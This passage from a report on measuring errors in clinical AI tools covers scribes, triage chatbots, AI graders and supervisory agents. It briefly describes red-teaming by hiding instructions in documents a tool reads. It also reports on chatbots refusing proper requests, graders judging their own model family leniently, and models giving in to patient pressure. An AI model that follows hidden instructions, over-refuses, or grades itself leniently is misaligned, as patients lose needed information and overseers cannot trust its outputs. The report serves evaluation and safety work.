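| Unsupported statements | Sentences the source does not support | All sentences in the output | Someone could treat a patient because of it | The recording or record, compared with the output |
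| Omissions | Needed facts that are missing | All facts reviewers listed as needed | The missing fact would change treatment | The source record |
| Missed escalation | Emergencies not sent for urgent care | All emergencies | The condition worsens fast | Conversations linked to later hospital records |
| Needless escalation | Non-emergencies sent for urgent care | All non-emergencies | Unneeded tests or treatment cause harm | The same linked records |
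| Going beyond the intended use | Conversations with out-of-scope advice | All conversations sampled | Following the advice could cause harm | Real conversations |
| False confidence | Firm answers | Questions with no settled answer | The reader has no reason to check | Purpose-written test questions |
| Inconsistency | Cases whose advice differs between runs | Cases run a fixed number of times | The runs differ in urgency or treatment | Repeated test runs |
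| Unequal performance | Any error above, within one patient group | The same denominator, within that group | The underlying error is serious and the gap is large | Results joined to patient characteristics |
| Privacy and security | Disclosures to the wrong person; successful attacks | All outputs; all attacks tried | Many people or very sensitive data | Access logs and security tests |
| Over-reliance | Wrong outputs that users accept | Wrong outputs that users see | The accepted error is serious | Edit logs and simulations |

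### Unsupported statements and omissions

A statement is unsupported if the source does not back it up, even if it is true. This is different from a factual error. If a record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, a summary that repeats the error is false but supported, and the hospital has to correct the record rather than the tool.

Inferences are harder to classify. A note might say "type 2 diabetes" because the patient takes metformin and talked about blood sugar, though nobody named the disease. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from a vendor's research team, argues that medical inference is not the same as fabrication. Counting reasonable inferences as supported cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1%, with no change to the notes. But a vendor benefits from this more lenient definition, and plausible inferences can be wrong. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored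 summaries*, an AI summary stated that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's diabetes control was worsening. According to the record, the patient had tolerated the lower dose and the repeat blood test had not been done.

To count omissions, reviewers should list the facts that belong in the output before they read it. Otherwise a fluent summary will influence what they think it needed to include. Omissions are easy to confuse with misplaced information, such as an allergy that appears only under social history. The hospital should decide in advance whether to count misplaced facts as omissions, because they are present but a hurried reader may miss them.

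A short invented discharge summary shows how the scoring works:

1. Mrs Ortiz, 71, came in with fever and a cough.
2. A chest X-ray showed pneumonia in her right lung.
3. She had antibiotics by drip for two days and then as tablets.
4. Her fever settled and her oxygen level returned to normal.
5. She has never smoked.
6. She takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat.
7. She went home on day four with five more days of antibiotics.
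8. Her family doctor will see her in two weeks.

The record has no smoking history, so sentence 5 is unsupported. It might influence a decision about a follow-up scan, so its severity is 3. The reviewers had listed ten facts that the summary should contain, and two are missing. One is an ankle fracture in 1998, and omitting it has a severity of 2. The other is that her antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin and she needs a blood test within three days. Without the test she could bleed badly before her appointment in two weeks, so this omission has a severity of at least 4.

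One of the eight sentences is unsupported (12.5%). Two of the ten facts are missing (20%), but only one of those omissions is dangerous (10% of the facts). The share of notes with an error is 100%. All of these figures are correct, so a vendor and a critic could each choose one to suit their case.

The unit matters just as much across many notes. Suppose a hospital reviews 100 summary notes, two for each of 50 patients, with eight sentences in each note. It finds 16 unsupported sentences, or 2% of all sentences. If the errors are in 16 notes for 16 different patients, they affect 16% of notes and 32% of patients. If they are all in four notes, they affect 4% of notes.

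*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which doctors annotated 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. That is about 191 sentences across 450 notes, so up to 42% of the notes could have contained one. The doctors judged 44% of the hallucinations significant enough to affect diagnosis or management. The study's 3.45% omission rate is a share of sentences in the transcript, so adding it to the hallucination rate would be meaningless.

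### Missed and needless escalation

Escalation means sending a patient to more urgent care. Missed escalations and unnecessary ones need separate rates, because a chatbot could avoid missing any emergency by sending everyone to an emergency department. According to Innolitics, FDA would also look at how long the device takes to escalate as a conversation develops.

Poor escalation is different from poor medical knowledge, though people often confuse the two. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios, some with the help of a language model. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all since superseded. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but recommended the right level of care in only 56.3%.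 People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than people who relied on their usual resources, and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

Newer models would probably score higher, but the gap between how well the models perform alone and how well people perform when using them is still a reason for caution. Patients leave out details and may misread the reply. A manufacturer that pastes a complete case description into its chatbot is testing an easier task than the one patients face.

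### Going beyond the intended use, and false confidence

Out-of-scope advice can be medically correct, so it is a different risk from harmful advice, though people confuse the two. Zhou counts any advice outside a feature's declared purpose as a failure, because it may breach a regulatory or professional boundary even when it is right. Four of the seven scribes that Draper and colleagues tested suggested a diagnosis the clinician had not made. Each did so once, in a consultation about prostate symptoms, and the diagnosis was typically benign enlargement of the prostate. The scenario may well have implied that diagnosis, but suggesting it is outside the purpose of a tool the hospital bought to write notes.

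Making the tool refuse more often is an obvious way to reduce unsafe answers, so testers should also count how often it refuses proper requests. A discharge chatbot that won't repeat a patient's own medication times, for example, avoids some unsafe answers but withholds information the patient needs.

*False confidence* is the use of firmer language than the evidence allows. Accuracy alone doesn't measure it, because a tool can give a wrong answer with proper caution or a lucky right answer with none. Testers therefore need some questions that experts consider unsettled and others that lack a necessary fact, so that the right response is to express doubt or ask for the missing fact. If the tool states percentages, testers can also check that about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely are correct.

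In notes, false confidence often means that a plan is recorded as a completed act. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes and found an ECG recorded as done when the clinic still had to book it, and a choice between two antibiotics recorded as two prescriptions. They graded 44 of 46 such findings critical, because the next doctor may not order a test that appears to have been done.

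In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, doctors testing Google's AMIE system described some of its output as overconfident or dogmatic. They noted hallucinations in 8 of 107 cases, but they commented on only 41, so there may have been more. AMIE often corrected a hallucination when a cardiologist challenged it, but confident wording makes a challenge less likely.

### Inconsistency across repeated runs

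Different wording between runs is harmless, so testers should count a case as inconsistent only if the runs would lead to different care, for example "go to hospital now" in one and "see your doctor this week" in another. They also have to fix the number of runs per case, because a vendor could otherwise lower its reported inconsistency by running each case fewer times. If a tool gets a case right 90% of the time, five runs have a 41% chance of including at least one wrong answer, and ten runs have a 65% chance.

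Inconsistency differs from drift because an inconsistent tool can give two different answers to the same question on the same afternoon. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a tool may give the same dangerous advice on every run.

### Unequal performance across patient groups

A tester measures performance in a patient group by calculating one of the rates above for that group alone. Suppose a triage chatbot has 1,000 conversations about emergencies, 940 in English and 60 in Spanish. It misses 18 of the English ones (1.9%) and 6 of the Spanish ones (10%). The overall miss rate is 2.4%, well within a 5% limit, but the chatbot is about five times as likely to miss an emergency in Spanish as in English.

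Overall accuracy is a poor rate to compare between groups because it counts all errors equally. A chatbot could be 95% accurate in both English and Spanish, but its English errors could mostly send people to the hospital needlessly while its Spanish errors mostly miss emergencies. Reporting only the ratio between groups can also mislead, because 0.1% versus 0.5% and 2% versus 10% are both fivefold differences, but the second affects far more people in groups of the same size.

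A gap may also reflect differences in the patients' illnesses. If the Spanish speakers are older and have vaguer symptoms, their cases may be harder in any language. Testers can separate the two explanations by giving the chatbot the same cases in both languages. But a professional translation doesn't read like a message a worried person types on a phone, so testers need real conversations as well.

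Many hospitals record age and sex reliably, language less so, and dialect or literacy rarely. Patients with missing information should form their own group, because leaving them out may remove the people for whom the tool works worst. The 10% figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 60 Spanish conversations. A later section covers sample size.

A single complaint is weak evidence of bias. In a hospital test of a chart summariser, one doctor noticed that a summary had left out a severe premenstrual disorder, even though it had led to a change in the patient's medication. The doctor wondered whether the model tended to omit women's symptoms. To find out, the hospital would have to compare how often summaries omit conditions like this one with how often they omit other conditions that led to a change of treatment.

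### Privacy, security and adversarial testing

Privacy failures include showing one patient's details to another, keeping conversations longer than the rules allow, and sending records to a supplier without authority. Some of these never appear in an output, so reviewers who read only notes will miss them. Reviewers can also mistake a name the tool made up for a leak. One scribe that Fox and colleagues tested could not make out a patient's name and called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A reviewer who finds an unfamiliar name should check whether it belongs to another patient.

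Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make a tool fail. Testers might pretend to be in distress, hide instructions in a document that the tool will read, or lead it out of scope over many turns. It is good at finding failures that ordinary users would rarely trigger, and each failure can become a permanent test case. Testers should run it on the finished product, as in benchmarking.

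A success rate in these tests does not measure how often a tool errs in use. In an older study that DiMe summarises, 20% of 1,504 responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were judged inappropriate. People still quote that figure, but the models are now retired or outdated and the prompts were meant to expose their weaknesses, so it does not mean that one in five answers from a current hospital tool is unsafe.

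### Clinicians' over-reliance

Most hospital tools depend on a clinician to catch their errors, so over-reliance increases the harm from every other kind of error. The right measure of over-reliance is the share of *wrong* outputs that clinicians accept. Hospitals more often track how many drafts clinicians sign without edits, which is easier, but a high figure could mean either that the drafts are excellent or that clinicians aren't reading them.

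In the radiology study that Nina Kottler presented, editing cut the share of AI drafts with significant errors from 4.8% to 1%. If the editing introduced no new errors, the specialist missed significant errors in about one in five of the drafts that had them. The miss rate could be higher for a tired doctor signing notes at the end of a clinic. Fox and colleagues counted errors in unsigned drafts and did not measure this rate. A hospital can measure it in a simulation by planting known errors, which it can't do in real patients' notes.

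### Error rates in recent studies

The two scribe studies below tested commercial products. The other three studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, so their rates may not hold for current tools. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* describes Draelos and colleagues' study of patients' questions. The chart summariser is the one from the premenstrual disorder example, which Kahl, Frieden and colleagues tested at UC San Diego (*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 2026). The emergency department summaries come from Williams and colleagues (*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 2025).

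| Study | Tool | Sample | Result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes, mid-2026 | 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations | 31.3% of notes had at least one verified failure | 476 of 617 graded findings were critical |
| Draper and colleagues | Seven commercial scribes, 2024–25 | 56 notes from eight acted consultations | Median of 1 to 6 omissions per consultation, depending on the product | 18.8% of hallucinations and 5.3% of omissions rated 4 or higher |
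| Kahl and colleagues | Summariser built into the record system, GPT-4 of March 2023 | Ten doctors' comments on 147 summaries | 46 comments on missing information, 5 on false information | Not rated |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100 emergency department summaries | Hallucinations in 42%, omissions in 47% | Low average potential for harm |
| Draelos and colleagues | Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 | 888 answers to 222 patients' questions | 5% to 13% of answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot | "Unsafe" was itself the severity judgement |

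Fox and colleagues' study is the most useful for a hospital buying a scribe today, because the three products are recent and all wrote up the same consultations. The largest group of failures involved allergies and medicines. In one note, a scribe changed a patient's ibuprofen to nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. In another, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold it during a heart attack. Two of the products also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The lead author works for Composo, a company that sells AI evaluation, so he has some interest in showing that scribes need evaluating.

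The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers judged. In a sample of 115 notes, the share with a verified failure was 28% under the strict standard used for that figure and 97% under a lenient one that also counted minor or arguable errors. Unless two vendors use the same standard, a buyer can't tell from their error rates which product is better. The next section covers who does the judging and how.

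The conditions of a test can also create errors. The scribes had no patient record, so they sometimes invented a name, a sex or a date. Excluding those errors, the rate falls to 24.8%. Likewise, 15 of the hallucinations that Williams and colleagues counted filled in text that the researchers had blanked out for privacy. A hospital's own records would have fewer such gaps, but the models would still tend to fill gaps with invented facts.

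Kahl and colleagues counted comments, so their figures are not error rates. Doctors comment on what they notice, and they notice omissions less easily than false statements, which makes the 46 comments on missing information more striking. Another 27 concerned a limit on how much text the tool could read, which needs a different remedy because the tool can't summarise a note it never received. The most worrying false statement described a patient's severe narrowing of a heart valve as moderate. Comments are still good for discovering kinds of failure. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), which analysed 428 responses from 279 doctors, reported missing parts of the history and examination and incomplete lists of symptoms.

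The rates in the table don't show whether AI is worse than the people it assists, and the evidence on that is thin and mixed. In simulated primary care records, reviewers found 11 inaccuracies in summaries by AI and 12 in summaries by clinicians. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study by Palm and colleagues in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. Those reviewers may have defined hallucination very broadly, since they found it in a fifth of doctors' notes. A hospital that wants a fair comparison should score a sample of its clinicians' notes the same way it scores the AI's.

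### Different limits for different risks

In Draper and colleagues' study, a hallucination was more than three times as likely as an omission to be severe. But omissions made up 83.8% of all errors, so they accounted for 60% of the severe ones, and a hospital that set a limit only for hallucinations would overlook most severe errors.

Limits should therefore depend on both the kind of error and its severity. If a tool writes 1,000 discharge summaries a month, a hospital might tolerate negligible omissions in 10% of them (100 summaries), allow severity 4 omissions in no more than 0.5% (five summaries), and investigate every severity 5 error. These numbers are only illustrations. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues advise clinical and development teams to set limits together for each application rather than adopt universal cutoffs.

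Triage needs two limits, one on missed emergencies and one on needless escalation. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 50,000 monthly conversations are emergencies. A 1% limit on missed emergencies allows ten a month. A 5% limit on needless escalation applies to the other 49,000 conversations, so it allows 2,450 unnecessary trips to the hospital, enough to overwhelm a small emergency department. Tightening either limit usually makes the other harder to meet, so the hospital has to decide how many needless visits it will accept to avoid one missed emergency.

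Draper and colleagues tried two ways to combine all this into one score. The linear score adds up the severity ratings. The exponential score replaces each rating *w* with e^*w* − e, so an error counts for 4.67 points at severity 2, 51.9 at severity 4 and 146 at severity 5. Suppose product A makes twelve negligible errors, and product B makes three negligible errors and one that could kill.

| | Linear score | Exponential score |
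|---|---|---|
| Product A: twelve errors of severity 2 | 24 | 56 |
| Product B: three errors of severity 2, one of severity 5 | 11 | 160 |

Lower is better, so B does better on the linear score and A does better on the exponential one. The exponential score is more sensible here, but it still counts 32 negligible errors as slightly worse than one potentially fatal error. Neither score would show that the fatal error affects only patients on warfarin, or only those who speak Spanish. A composite score can help a hospital decide which of twenty products to examine first. When deciding whether a product stays in use, it is safer to have a separate limit for each serious risk, so that good results on one can't make up for a failure on another.

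## How to tell whether an output was wrong: clinicians, records and AI graders

A limit on errors is useful only if someone can tell which outputs are wrong. Testers do this by comparing each output with a reference standard, a judgement or record that they treat as correct. For a tool that reads the dose off a pill bottle, the reference standard is the label. A discharge summary is harder to check, because two good doctors would write different summaries of the same hospital stay and both could be right.

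Comparing an output's wording with that of a correct answer doesn't help much in telling whether the output is wrong. "She should stop warfarin" and "She should not stop warfarin" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" share no words and mean the same thing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, that the older automatic scores measure similarity of wording rather than medical correctness.

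Testers can get a judgement from four sources, which differ in cost, speed and bias.

| Source | Cost | Speed | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians scoring against a rubric | High, because each output takes a clinician's time | Days to weeks | Some reviewers are stricter than others |
| Later facts in the patient's record | Low per case, once the hospital has linked its records | Days to months | Some patients go elsewhere, and the output may have influenced the record |
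| Users' edits and complaints | Very low | Immediate | Users report only what they notice |
| AI graders | Low per output, plus clinicians' time to validate the grader | Seconds to minutes | The grader may share the tool's mistakes |

### Clinicians with a rubric

A rubric is a written set of scoring rules. For example, a rule might require reviewers to fail any summary that omits a drug allergy listed in the record, even if the reaction was mild. Without that rule, if the allergy had caused only a rash, one reviewer might pass the summary and another might fail it. According to Innolitics, FDA's discussion paper calls for rubrics based on clinical guidelines or validated by experts.

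Clinicians disagree even with a rubric. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues write that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more. They add that doctors' diagnoses of pneumonia, breast cancer and psychiatric conditions varied just as much before AI.

The raw rate of agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 notes and each fails ten, but they agree on only five of those ten. They still agree on 90 notes out of 100, because they both pass 85. Two people who each failed ten notes at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, subtracts this chance agreement:

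kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to judge AI answers to questions from medical students' flashcards. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612, even though they could see the flashcard's answer. They agreed much less on how difficult the questions were. Judging whether a discharge summary has left out something important is harder than marking a flashcard, so agreement would probably be lower. If different reviewers score summaries in March and June, a fall in the error rate from 6% to 5% may be due only to the change in reviewers.

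Blinding removes some bias. Reviewers should score alone, without knowing which product or version wrote the note, or whether a person did. They also shouldn't know what happened to the patient, because a reviewer who knows that a patient died is likely to judge the advice more harshly. Blinding is rarely perfect, since reviewers who read many notes learn to recognise a product's style.

An adjudicator settles the remaining disagreements. Philipp and colleagues gave most questions to two physicians and brought in another when those two disagreed. Physicians could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge, which is worth copying because otherwise they have to guess. A case can still be ambiguous after an adjudicator labels it, so a hospital should also report how often it needed one.

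FDA is considering adjudicators who are independent of both the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer. Arnold & Porter notes that qualified third parties might do this work and maintain the test data.

### A panel's consensus or a median clinician

FDA suggests two comparators, a panel's consensus and a median clinician, which set different standards. Suppose a panel agrees on how urgent each of 100 triage cases is. Five ordinary clinicians then assess the same cases and match the panel on 72, 80, 84, 89 and 94 of them. A chatbot that matches the panel on 86 does better than the median clinician, who matched it on 84, but still disagrees with the panel on 14 cases.

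A manufacturer that uses the median clinician's performance as the pass mark still needs a panel, or facts from the record, to determine which answers are right and score both the clinicians and the device.

The choice of clinicians also affects the result. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency asking whether the comparison should use generalists or specialists. FDA also says that, depending on the intended use, the right comparison may involve the clinician and device working together. This makes sense for a note-writing tool, because the signed note goes into the record, but a chatbot that patients use alone has to meet the standard by itself.

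### What the record shows later

Testers can check some outputs against what later happened to the patient. If a chatbot tells a patient to see a doctor next week, and two days later the patient is in intensive care with sepsis, that is stronger evidence of an error than a reviewer's opinion of the conversation.

The main problem is that some patients are missing from the records. Suppose the chatbot advised 1,000 people to book a routine appointment. The hospital finds later records for 600 of them, and 12 of the 600 had sepsis. The overall share with sepsis is 1.2% if none of the other 400 had it, and 2% if they had it at the same rate as the 600. It could be higher still if the sickest people went to a nearer hospital. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues would like monitoring to include patients' outcomes, but warn that organisations hold the data in separate systems.

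The tool can also affect the record that testers use to check it. If an AI scribe invents an asthma diagnosis and the doctor signs the note, next year's record will list asthma, and a tester who looks there will conclude that the scribe was right. It is safer to use evidence the tool could not have influenced, such as a laboratory result or the recording of the visit.

A good outcome doesn't prove that the advice was good. If a chatbot tells a patient with crushing chest pain to stay at home, that is bad advice even if the pain turns out to be indigestion. Testers therefore often need both records to find the cases that went badly and clinicians to judge whether the advice was reasonable given what the patient had said.

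### Edits, complaints and silence

When a doctor changes "left knee" to "right knee" in an AI draft, the edit is useful evidence of an error, even if the doctor never files a report. Many other edits only change the style, so someone has to sort the edits before counting errors.

An unedited draft is not necessarily correct, since the clinician may not have read it closely. If doctors sign 800 AI-drafted notes unchanged and 5% of them contain an error, 40 faulty notes enter the record and none of those errors appear in the edit log. The hospital can find them only by having clinicians review some of the unchanged notes.

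Complaints are similar, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* describes a University of Oxford proposal to build mandatory feedback into the screens of AI health tools. This would distinguish users who approved an output from users who gave no opinion. But a doctor who has to rate forty drafts a day will probably start clicking "fine" without thinking, and the hospital could mistake those clicks for evidence that the drafts were good.

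### How an AI grader works

An AI grader is a language model that scores another model's output, a method researchers usually call "LLM-as-a-judge". Li and colleagues reviewed healthcare studies of the method and counted seven from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

To check a discharge summary, a tester gives the grader the source record, the summary and a rubric. One way to run the check is as follows:

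1. The grader splits the summary into separate claims.
2. It looks for each claim in the record and labels the claim supported, contradicted or not found.
3. It compares the summary with a list of the facts that clinicians said it should contain, and marks any that are missing.
4. It rates the severity of each error and quotes the relevant passage of the record, so that a clinician can check its work.

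In the invented summary for Mrs Ortiz, the grader should label "She has never smoked" as not found. It needs the record to do this, because the sentence is plausible. Only six of the studies Li and colleagues reviewed had the grader retrieve outside evidence, such as guidelines or extracts from patient records, although others may have put the source text in the prompt.

Testers can also show the grader examples of scored outputs or train it on clinicians' past scores. A hospital that cannot send records to an outside supplier can train a smaller grader to run on its own computers, though Li and colleagues note that this may reduce accuracy.

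### How closely graders match clinicians

To validate a grader, the tester has clinicians score a sample of outputs without seeing the grader's scores, then compares the two sets. In the flashcard study, Philipp and colleagues tested nine graders on 3,800 questions, each with five AI answers. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for individual physicians against the consensus of their colleagues. All nine graders used their lowest reasoning settings and several were small models, so the strongest current models may do better. The researchers caution that their results do not establish clinical safety.

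AI graders do best on narrow questions. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for tasks such as detecting whether a model had changed its diagnosis after a clinician argued with it. When a clinician checked the results, at least 95% of the items GPT-5.1 flagged were correct, and it had flagged at least 96% of the items it should have.

Agreement between a grader and a physician falls when the question calls for more judgement, so a single overall figure can hide differences between types of error. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) compared a grader with a physician on 650 blinded samples of medical text. Kappa was 0.76 for confidently stated errors, 0.61 for invented details about a patient, 0.44 for misread clues and 0.42 for misapplied medical terms.

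*AI Consilium* (2026) cites Croxford and colleagues' 2025 study, which found high agreement between AI graders and people on clinical summaries. The paper also describes a comparison of five graders with clinicians, in which even the best grader reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a grader separately on each criterion, which seems right, because a hospital that has shown its grader can spot missing medicines knows very little about whether the grader can spot unsafe advice.

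A grader can also be consistently lenient. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested how models respond to pressure from simulated emergency patients. Two physicians and a panel of three AI graders classified 95 of the conversations and agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had given in (kappa 0.94 and 0.96). But the AI panel classed 55.8% of the conversations as appropriate refusals, compared with 49.5% and 44.2% for the two physicians. The panel had apparently counted some evasive answers as appropriate refusals.

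Some validation results are much weaker evidence than they look. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), the AI graders and clinicians agreed perfectly on hallucinations in 30 assessments because both passed every output. A grader that always answered "pass" would have scored just as well. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 between a grader's scores and physicians' scores on 150 outputs. These correlations show that the two rank outputs similarly, but a grader that scored every output one point higher than the physicians did would still correlate perfectly with them.

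Overall agreement is also a poor test when errors are rare. In a 2024 submission to FDA, Innolitics proposed that engineers and radiologists audit an AI grader against an acceptance rate above 95%, with a second model checking the first. If that rate means overall agreement, a grader can reach it without catching any errors. When 4% of notes contain an error, a grader that passes every note agrees with the clinicians 96% of the time. The validation sample therefore needs to include many outputs that clinicians have judged wrong, even if the tester has to plant some errors.

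### How graders fail

**Shared errors.** A grader may accept a false statement because it would have made the same mistake. In Philipp and colleagues' study, four of the five models that graded their own answers did so more leniently than graders from other model families. Five of six comparisons between related models also showed favouritism. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues prefer a grader from a different model family than the tool it grades. This helps, but different companies train their models on much of the same text, so some shared errors will remain.

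Using several graders helps less when they miss the same errors. If three graders each miss 20% of errors, a majority vote misses about 10% when their misses are independent, but still 20% when all three miss the same ones. In the study of eleven criteria, combining graders into a jury improved agreement with clinicians only slightly.

Li and colleagues report that graders may favour longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or the first of two answers. Testers can hide the source of each answer, randomise the order, control for length and repeat the scoring. The wording of the rubric can also change the scores, so testers can rephrase it without changing its meaning and count how many outputs get a different label.

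**Most AI graders abstained too rarely.** Physicians in the flashcard study abstained more often as questions became harder. Seven of the nine AI graders abstained in no more than 0.51% of their evaluations, and two of the strongest never did. A hospital therefore can't rely on an AI grader to identify the cases that should go to a clinician. It could instead run several independent checks and send a clinician every case where the results differ.

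An AI grader is a foundation model too, and its supplier can change or retire it. If the measured error rate of a hospital's notes doubles in the month the grader changes, the notes may be no worse than before. The hospital should keep a fixed set of outputs that clinicians have already scored, and run every new version of the grader on that set before using its results. It should also avoid changing the tool and the grader in the same month.

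The clinicians' scores can be wrong too. If the reviewers who validated the grader routinely overlooked missing test results, a grader that makes the same mistake will look accurate.

### Correcting an error rate for the grader's mistakes

Suppose an AI grader flags 8% of a hospital's notes as containing a serious error. The true error rate is probably not 8%, because the grader misses some errors and flags some good notes. Validation gives two numbers for correcting the figure. Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that it passes. The flagged notes are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

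flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.95, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%.

Of 1,000 notes, 40 are wrong. The grader flags 32 of these and misses 8, but it also flags 48 of the 960 correct notes. Only 32 of the 80 flagged notes, or 40%, contain an error. False alarms outnumber the errors caught because there are so many more correct notes than wrong ones.

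The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. When errors are rare, specificity matters most. If specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 6.5%, and if it were 0.93, the rate would be 1.4%. At 0.92, false alarms would account for every flag and the corrected rate would be zero. Changing the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 only raises the corrected rate from 4% to 4.6%.

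Suppose clinicians validated the grader on 100 wrong notes and 300 correct ones, and the hospital then used it to grade 1,000 notes. If the hospital knew the grader's accuracy exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would run from about 1.8% to 6.2%. Allowing for uncertainty in the validation widens the interval to roughly 0.1% to 7.9%. Grading 100,000 notes would only narrow it to about 0.8% to 7.2%, because the grader's specificity would still be uncertain. To get a much better estimate, the hospital would need clinicians to score more of the correct notes.

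The formula also assumes that the grader is as accurate on this month's notes as it was on the validation sample. That may not be true if the tool starts making a new kind of mistake, or if the hospital uses the same grader on another vendor's product. The grader may also be less accurate for some patient groups or kinds of error, so the error rate for each needs its own sensitivity and specificity.

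### Independent graders and supervisory agents

FDA has itself been working on automated grading. According to its minutes of the November 2024 advisory meeting, Aldo Badano's team at the agency was developing model-based evaluations of AI-written radiology impressions. Badano described expert review as "resource-intensive and subjective", and said model-based evaluation needs careful oversight to avoid problems such as leakage between models.

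In the discussion paper, as Innolitics quotes it, FDA says its expectations about independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM", but it is less clear what makes an LLM independent. A manufacturer whose chatbot runs on one company's model could choose a grader from another company. But if the manufacturer's engineers also write the rubric and adjust the grader's prompt until the scores improve, the grader is hardly independent of the manufacturer. Independence would be more convincing if a third party controlled both the rubric and the grader. Innolitics adds that the grader must be validated on a sample that people have adjudicated, which is sound advice but the firm's own reading.

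Question 20 of the paper is about "machine-based supervisory agents". Unlike an ordinary grader, which scores outputs afterward, a supervisory agent could monitor a clinical AI as it works and stop an unsafe output before it reaches the patient.

Through a programme called ADVOCATE, the federal Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding three companies, including UpDoc, to build AI agents that manage patients with heart failure. It is also funding a Stanford team to build an AI agent to supervise those agents. According to ARPA-H, Stanford's system will first filter for unusual outputs, then apply fixed rules, and finally use a more thorough auditing agent that explains its verdict on each claim. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate the programme's results. ADVOCATE's manager, Haider Warraich, expects the supervisory agent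 to be harder to build than the clinical one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

The programme's call for proposals, ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), requires the supervisory agent to remain technically independent of the agents it monitors. The supervisory agent must decide whether an output can go ahead or should go to a clinician, and must switch the clinical agent into a safe mode if the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorates. Both kinds of agent will also learn from clinicians' feedback. If the same clinicians correct both, the two could miss the same errors even though they were developed separately.

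ARPA-H wants the supervisor to exceed 85% by the end of the first year, and 95% by the end of the second, on measures such as judging the clinical agent's accuracy. These targets do not separate missed errors from false alarms. If the supervisor had a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and 4% of outputs were wrong, it would stop 86 of every 1,000 outputs. Of those, 38 would be real errors and 48 false alarms. Another two errors would reach patients. Reviewing the 86 would be far less work for clinicians than checking all 1,000, the practice ARPA-H wants to move beyond.

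The first independent evaluation begins nine months into the programme and uses synthetic patients. Health systems will test the supervisor in real care only after two years of development, in studies that randomly assign patients to the clinical agent or usual care. ARPA-H also wants FDA to qualify the supervisor as a development tool that other manufacturers could use. Until there are results from patients, a supervisory agent is better used alongside clinicians' review than in place of it.

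## How to tell whether performance has worsened: sampling, drift and alarms

Suppose clinicians find serious errors in 8 of 400 discharge summaries in March and in 12 of 400 in June. The rate rose from 2% to 3%, but that does not prove the tool got worse. If the true rate is still 2%, a random sample of 400 will contain 12 or more errors about 11% of the time. A hospital needs a rule for distinguishing chance from a real decline, and it should choose the rule before seeing the numbers.

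### Three changes in the data, and a loss of performance

People use "drift" to mean several different things. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of change in the data from a loss of performance. In the table, *x* is what the tool receives and *y* is the correct answer.

| Change | What changes and what stays the same | Example |
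|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of *x* changes; the correct answer for a given *x* does not | A new record system loses some test results |
| Label shift | The mix of *y* changes; patients with a given *y* look the same as before | Flu becomes more common in winter |
| Concept drift | The correct answer for a given *x* changes; the mix of *x* does not | A new guideline changes the recommended treatment |
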